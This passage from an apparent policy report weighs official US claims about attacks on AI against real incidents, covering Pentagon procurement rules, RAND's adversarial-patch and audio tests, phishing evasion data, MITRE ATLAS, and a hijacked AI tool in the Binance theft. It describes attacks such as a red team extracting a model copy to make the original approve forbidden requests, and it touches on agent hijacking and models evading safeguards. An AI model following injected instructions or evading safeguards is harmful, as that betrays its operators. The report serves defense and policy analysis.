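Section 1513 concerns AI that the Pentagon buys. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) quotes its instruction to develop a framework for applying security standards and best practices. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) summarizes the section as requiring the Pentagon to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. The section could matter more to suppliers than any of the voluntary guidance because a company must accept a contract's terms to win it.

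### Thirty days to adopt a model

A month after Congress passed those provisions, the Pentagon released a strategy that prioritizes speed. In the commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that the strategy requires the military to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board therefore can't waive sections 1512 and 1513, but it might be able to waive some of the detailed rules that the Pentagon writes to carry them out.

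Thirty days could be enough for a prepared team to mount a serious attack on a new model, but probably not for an office that has no such team and relies on a standard set of known attacks. That method gave CAISI an attack success rate of 11% instead of 81%. Kane and Chaudhry write that in May the Pentagon went from one authorized supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Their main concern is unreliable answers rather than attacks, but the same shortage would affect testing for both.

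In June, President Trump reinforced the 30-day rule in a national security memorandum. The memorandum made assurance one of four pillars and defined it as ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follows the law. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum did not assign an office or funding to this work. The definition is also as broad as the one in chapter seven of NSCAI's report, and ordinary testing could satisfy much of it.

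The president's other text that month, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about AI as a weapon. It directs agencies to strengthen their cyberdefenses and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. It also lets developers voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government is to measure how well those models can attack computers. The order does not mention poisoning or prompt injection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had the same priority that week. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports his worry that companies were releasing models that amount to "cyber weapons".

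NSCAI distinguished between AI as a weapon and AI as a target, but agents make the two harder to separate. An attacker who hijacks an agent that is highly capable at hacking gains both that capability and whatever access the agent's owner gave it.

### The Army's agents and the Senate bill

The Army raised the risk of attacks on AI agents in August 2026, when it asked companies for agents to defend its networks. Under a pilot program called Project Griffin, agents would read data from the Army's many network sensors and respond to intruders faster than people can. Wayne Sok, a product manager for Army cyberdefense, told companies, "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026).

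Sok's worry is well founded, because such an agent has to read material that intruders can influence. Shipp and colleagues described a similar danger in 2020, in which an attacker slowly trains a network monitor to accept malicious traffic as normal. That monitor could only miss an attack, whereas an agent that can also disconnect computers or change settings could help carry one out.

The Army wants administrators to be able to set how confident the system must be before it acts, stop pending actions within seconds, and reverse commands. The system must also keep a complete record of what it does. These controls are close to what NCSC recommends, since most of them work even if someone has fooled the model. But while an administrator can reconnect a computer that an agent wrongly cut off, they can't take back information that has already reached an enemy.

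In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would set reporting rules for companies that supply such models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious weaknesses or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding them to be material. They would also have to disclose who has access to their models and training, and confirm every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

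The bill would help the Pentagon learn what its suppliers know, including cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. But as Vincent describes it, the bill combines reporting duties with voluntary guidance, so it would not require a company to show that its model can resist hijacking. A company that never looked for a weakness would have nothing to report. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the fiscal 2027 defense act proposes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It also proposes a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

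## Do the official threat claims match what happens in practice?

Public evidence supports some official claims about attacks on AI much better than others. Researchers have fooled deployed systems many times, so the claim that attackers could do it is well supported. Spammers, fraudsters and pranksters also attack deployed AI, mostly by simple means. Much less public evidence supports the danger that officials have described most often, in which an enemy uses a calculated pattern to make a military system or a car misread its camera images.

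### RAND tries to hide a Jeep

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, tested the military version of the claim for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined the Pentagon searching for a valuable enemy asset. AI systems search camera footage, radar images and intercepted speech, and people check whatever the systems flag. The enemy wants the AI to miss the asset. The researchers assumed the enemy had to change something physical, such as paint or a transmitted signal, because an enemy who could edit data inside the Pentagon's network could also do something more destructive there.

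The researchers first ran a digital test of how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and it classified 73% of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it with different amounts of information.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
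| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy made only ten points of difference, and the classifier was useless in every case. On these figures alone, the official warnings look justified.

In the physical test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the Jeep and along its route. The attacker had full knowledge of the three models used to detect the Jeep. Detection fell to nearly zero when the team added the patches digitally. Printed patches could confuse the models at about 100 feet, where the software mistook the Jeep for two separate objects, but they stopped working above that height because the camera could no longer make out the pattern.

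Military aircraft can watch from much farther away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle. They added that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, often enough for an aircraft to track the vehicle.

The calculation assumes, as disclosed in a footnote to the study, that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames of the same Jeep are almost identical, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer than calculated. The estimate of patch size is the better argument because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

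The models were also poorly suited to the task. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for deserts, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of distance than about how a purpose-built military detector would perform.

### Radar and speech

For radar, the team simulated foot-wide metal reflectors that show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles cut the detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back to 56%. Reflectors are also a strange way to hide a vehicle, since a bright spot on a radar image suggests a man-made object.

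The speech test compared a calculated attack with cruder methods. A system that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on normal recordings. The calculated attack, which adds static too faint to hear, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate, which listeners would not notice, reduced it to 32%. An enemy who wanted to avoid identification would therefore do better to use a cheap recorder with a lower sampling rate than to have a machine-learning expert calculate an attack.

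The comparison was unfair to the calculated attack, however, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. It worked every time against transcription in the team's tests. In one recording, a person hears "we plan on retreating" and the software transcribes "continue forward". The attack failed when the team sent it over a radio, but Zhang and colleagues cite a newer method that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when researchers played it through the air in quiet rooms. They wrote that attacks on speech systems could be approaching practical use.

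Overall, Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that attacks meant to hide things pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The finding doesn't cover decoys, which could swamp the people who check detections, or altered data delivered by hacking. They did not test poisoning or backdoors, and they finished their research in August 2021, before companies began connecting language models to email and files. They still advised the Pentagon to protect its training data and model parameters, combine different kinds of sensor, and set up teams that can respond quickly when someone fools a system.

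Clothing has the same problem as the patches. Kumar and Anderson show a sweater with a psychedelic pattern designed to make detectors miss the wearer. They concede that it works only in a controlled setting and generally doesn't help anyone avoid real surveillance, although elsewhere in the same text they call attacking AI "comically trivial".

### Why not knock the sign over?

RAND drew on an earlier criticism from inside the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that papers on defenses had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. One coauthor, Ian Goodfellow, had helped create the panda demonstration that JASON and the Congressional Research Service used.

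More than fifty papers on defenses assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture that the model gets right and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow these rules and found no compelling example. A malware author, for instance, chooses the starting program and can rewrite any part of it, as long as it still does its damage.

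Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Storms also blow signs over, so designers of self-driving cars already have to deal with missing signs. A car that can handle a missing sign, for example by checking a map, may also be able to handle a sign it misreads.

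People notice a fallen sign and put it back, whereas a few odd stickers might stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may last longer and be easier to deny. But they argue that the attacker prefers subtle changes and doesn't need them, so a defense that stops only subtle changes leaves the attacker plenty of other options.

Gilmer and colleagues do describe several attackers who were already active, including spammers who put their advertisements in images and people who crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match so that copyright software won't recognize it. Viewers accept the poor picture because the fight is free. These people attack classifiers for money, and the standard mathematical definition of robustness covers almost nothing they do.

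### What phishers actually do

Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group that included employees of Meta and the security company Norton, looked for real attackers who used the methods in research papers. Their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, concluded that attackers mostly use simple tactics. Computing a gradient means calculating which change to the input will do the most harm, as the makers of the panda image did. Hyrum Anderson also cowrote the book that calls attacks on AI trivial. The two positions are compatible, because an attacker has no reason to use mathematics on a system that is easy to fool without it.

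Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to decide. They report that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small group that they examined more closely, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

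The sample consists of pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it is least likely to include the most successful attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently labeled "safe" and would not have reached the experts. The paper is careful about this sort of problem, and answers "we cannot prove it (yet)" to its own question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

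They also examined Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block attackers who send large numbers of messages to see what gets through. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. A researcher who attacks a single model in a laboratory faces none of these obstacles.

The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Papers usually measure the effort of an attack in attempts, although a criminal may care more about time. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on attack algorithms. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on adversarial machine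 learning from four leading security conferences gave a cost in money, and none of those three counted people's time.

Later papers have mostly supported this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than published figures suggest. It attributes the high published figures to several common mistakes. Many papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and NIST's taxonomy gives a similar query count.

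Attackers may also prefer ordinary cyberattacks to mathematical attacks on a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary attacks on a computer system's AI will often be more practical for someone who already has access to the system. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, calls strong cyberdefense the first line of defense against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks.

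The absence of gradient calculations in real attacks is a good reason to doubt that adversarial training against tiny changes should be a priority, but it doesn't show that nobody attacks AI. How much it should reassure defenders depends on what they are trying to protect. A bank's customers can lose money to a phishing page whether or not the phisher calculated gradients. Attackers can also use trial and error instead, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out.

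### What is in MITRE's collection

ATLAS, MITRE's public list of attack techniques, includes case studies, which are the obvious place to look for real attacks. The collection of case studies has grown quickly.

| Release | Case studies |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 57 |

The first figure comes from MITRE (2021), the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the third from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff. The guide's description of the cases as real attacks on real AI systems is an overstatement. In the early version that NSCAI cited, only three of the 11 cases came from the field, and the rest came from researchers or red teams.

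CyberDefenders does not divide the 57 in this way, but its four chosen examples are similarly mixed. Two are the work of researchers or red teams. In one of these, Microsoft's red team copied an internal model by querying it, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the original approve requests for computing resources that it should have refused. The third example is prompt injection in general rather than a particular incident. Only the fourth is clearly a field attack. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, for amusement rather than money.

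Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique in its ATLAS data as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the list by grade. This makes it much easier to check a claim that some kind of attack is happening. But one incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so the grade doesn't distinguish an attack that happened once from one that happens every day.

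The rise from 33 cases to 57 in eight months is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common. During part of that time, MITRE worked with companies such as JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike on a project that contributed more than 20 case studies. MITRE also made it easier for outsiders to submit case studies. More people looking for cases will find more of them even if the number of attacks stays the same.

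### Does breaking defenses count as evidence?

Those who take the threat seriously can also point to the record of failed defenses. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses and broke seven, all from a single conference. By that summer, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than their inventors had reported. Some of the original results should have looked suspicious because the model held up better against an attacker with full knowledge than against one with none. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything the other can, so such a result usually means that the test was too weak.

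This record is strong evidence that a determined expert can beat most defenses, and an agency that buys a "robust" model should take it seriously. But it doesn't show how many such experts are trying, and the number of real attacks depends on that. Officials also have better evidence of weakness than of harm for agents based on language models, since the high success rates in US government tests came from testers, not real attackers.

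### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The Binance hack involved one of the company's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the change was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did.

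The theft is the best single piece of evidence that attacks on AI happen outside laboratories, because the attackers meant harm, the target was in daily use, and the loss was $6.3 billion. The whole loss can't be attributed to the AI tool, since the hackers also needed the interviews and the other steps, and might have found another way in without the tool. The case is much closer to NCSC's warning that developers should limit what an AI system can do once an attacker controls it than to the experiments in which altered images of a panda or a stop sign fooled image classifiers.

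Whether the theft counts as adversarial machine learning depends on how the hackers took over the tool. If they fed it text that the model obeyed, NIST's taxonomy covers the attack. If they stole an employee's password and used the tool as that employee, it was ordinary cybercrime. Strictly limiting what the tool is allowed to do helps in both cases, but only the first would support the claim that models themselves are the weak point.

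### Failures without an attacker

Most of the worst documented harms involving AI had no attacker. In March 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving test car that nobody had tampered with killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. RAND used the case to study how several sensors can fail together. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded its record of where she had been moving, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

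The military has had failures of this kind too. Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental Air Force system for detecting missiles that was 90% accurate at first but only about 25% accurate in field tests. It had been trained only on missiles at a slanted angle and could not recognize vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed it. The best attack on RAND's radar detector reduced its average precision by 25 points, while the unfamiliar angle reduced the Air Force system's accuracy by about 65 points. The measures differ, but an enemy would have had little reason to attack a system that already failed so often.

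A much more serious case occurred in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

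Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

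The press accounts do not blame an attack on the model. If they are right about the cause, a model that resisted every altered image and hidden instruction would have made no difference, because the information it received was already wrong. Checking the age of the intelligence, heeding the warnings and giving people time to review each target might have helped. If officials take "robustness" to mean only resistance to attack, they could fund a lot of research that would not prevent another failure like the one at Minab.

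The known record doesn't show that accidents will always matter more than attacks, because ordinary failures are easier to find. A crash leaves a wreck, and in the Uber case a federal agency reconstructed the last seconds in detail. An enemy with a working attack on a targeting system would keep it secret and might save it for a war. The sceptics' evidence is also mostly about evasion, not backdoors, which are designed to cause no trouble until someone uses them. The record is a reason to spend more on ordinary reliability now, but it can't rule out a rare and very damaging attack later.

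### Can the usual way of handling software flaws cope?

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually report it to the developer, the flaw gets a public number, and the developer releases a patch. In July 2022, research centers at Georgetown and Stanford brought together people from industry, universities, law and government to discuss whether this process can work for AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) presents the results. The organizers included Andrew Lohn, a coauthor of the RAND study, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, whose work NSCAI had used to argue that the threat was real.

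They concluded that existing methods are general enough to start with but need changes, because flaws in AI differ from ordinary ones. A model's flaws come from the combination of its training data and training method, so developers may not be able to predict them before training. Fixing a flaw can require expensive retraining, which may make the model worse at its normal job, and some flaws can't be fixed. Some companies update their models continuously or run slightly different versions on many devices, so a flaw may exist in one copy and not in another.

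People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a face-recognition system fails on someone in sunglasses, that person may be trying to fool it or just shielding their eyes from the sun. Including every such failure in a public list would make it unmanageably long, but leaving them all out would miss some real attacks.

Because patches are often impractical, Musser and colleagues expect companies to leave systems with known flaws running and limit the damage. They recommend that companies plan for this and decide when a flaw is bad enough to justify taking a system offline. They see no need to change anti-hacking laws for AI. They also want governments to go beyond writing standards and provide places to test models or ways to audit them.

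Workshop participants said that attacks had mostly occurred in research settings, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems. They expected attacks to be most common where criminals could make money or a state could gain an advantage. The Binance theft offered both money and state advantage, if the FBI is right about North Korea.

### What an incident report would have to record

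Most participants endorsed a recommendation that organizations share information about attacks on their AI. Reports that contain only a date, a victim and the word "attack" will do little to show whether the sceptics' account or the official one is correct. They would need to include details that are easy to lose after an incident.

| What to record | What it would help decide |
|---|---|
| Who attacked, and for what purpose | Whether this was a crime, a prank or a test |
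| The exact input and the exact version of the model | Whether the attacker calculated the input or guessed |
| What the model did and what other software did | Whether the harm depended on fooling the model |
| The attacker's access, time and number of attempts | Whether other attackers could afford to copy the method |
| The damage, and what stopped it from being worse | Which defenses are worth paying for |
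| Ordinary failures of the same system | Whether attacks or accidents do more harm |

The input matters most for the argument about gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues support research on the forensics of adversarial examples, which tries to tell afterward whether someone designed an input to fool a model. Investigators can't do this if the company has deleted the input or replaced the model, and a company that retrains every week may replace the model before anyone notices the attack.

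Attack counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many AI systems are in use. MITRE's collection grew by 73% between September 2025 and May 2026, but if the number of systems grew by the same proportion, the number of recorded cases per system did not change. Reports of failed attacks would help too, because ten thefts in ten attempts call for very different spending on defense than ten in a million.

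Incident reports will still miss attacks that nobody notices. One remedy is to check a random sample of what a model has accepted. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied produced about 9,000 uncertain pages in a month, but these could not reveal the phishing pages it had called safe. If experts had instead checked 9,000 random pages that the detector had called safe, and one in 1,000 was really phishing, they would have found only about nine successful evasions, but could have examined each for signs of calculation.

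The reporting rules before Congress would only partly fill the gap in records. The Senate bill from October 2026 covers large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, so it would not have applied to a cryptocurrency exchange as such or to a company that runs a spam filter. Until better records exist, organizations have to estimate their risk. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a method that ranks possible attacks by feasibility, likely success and damage, based on the system owner's answers to questions about the system and a particular kind of attacker. Its success rates come from published research, however, and if those rates are as inflated as the tests on cloud services suggest, the rankings will overstate some of the risks.
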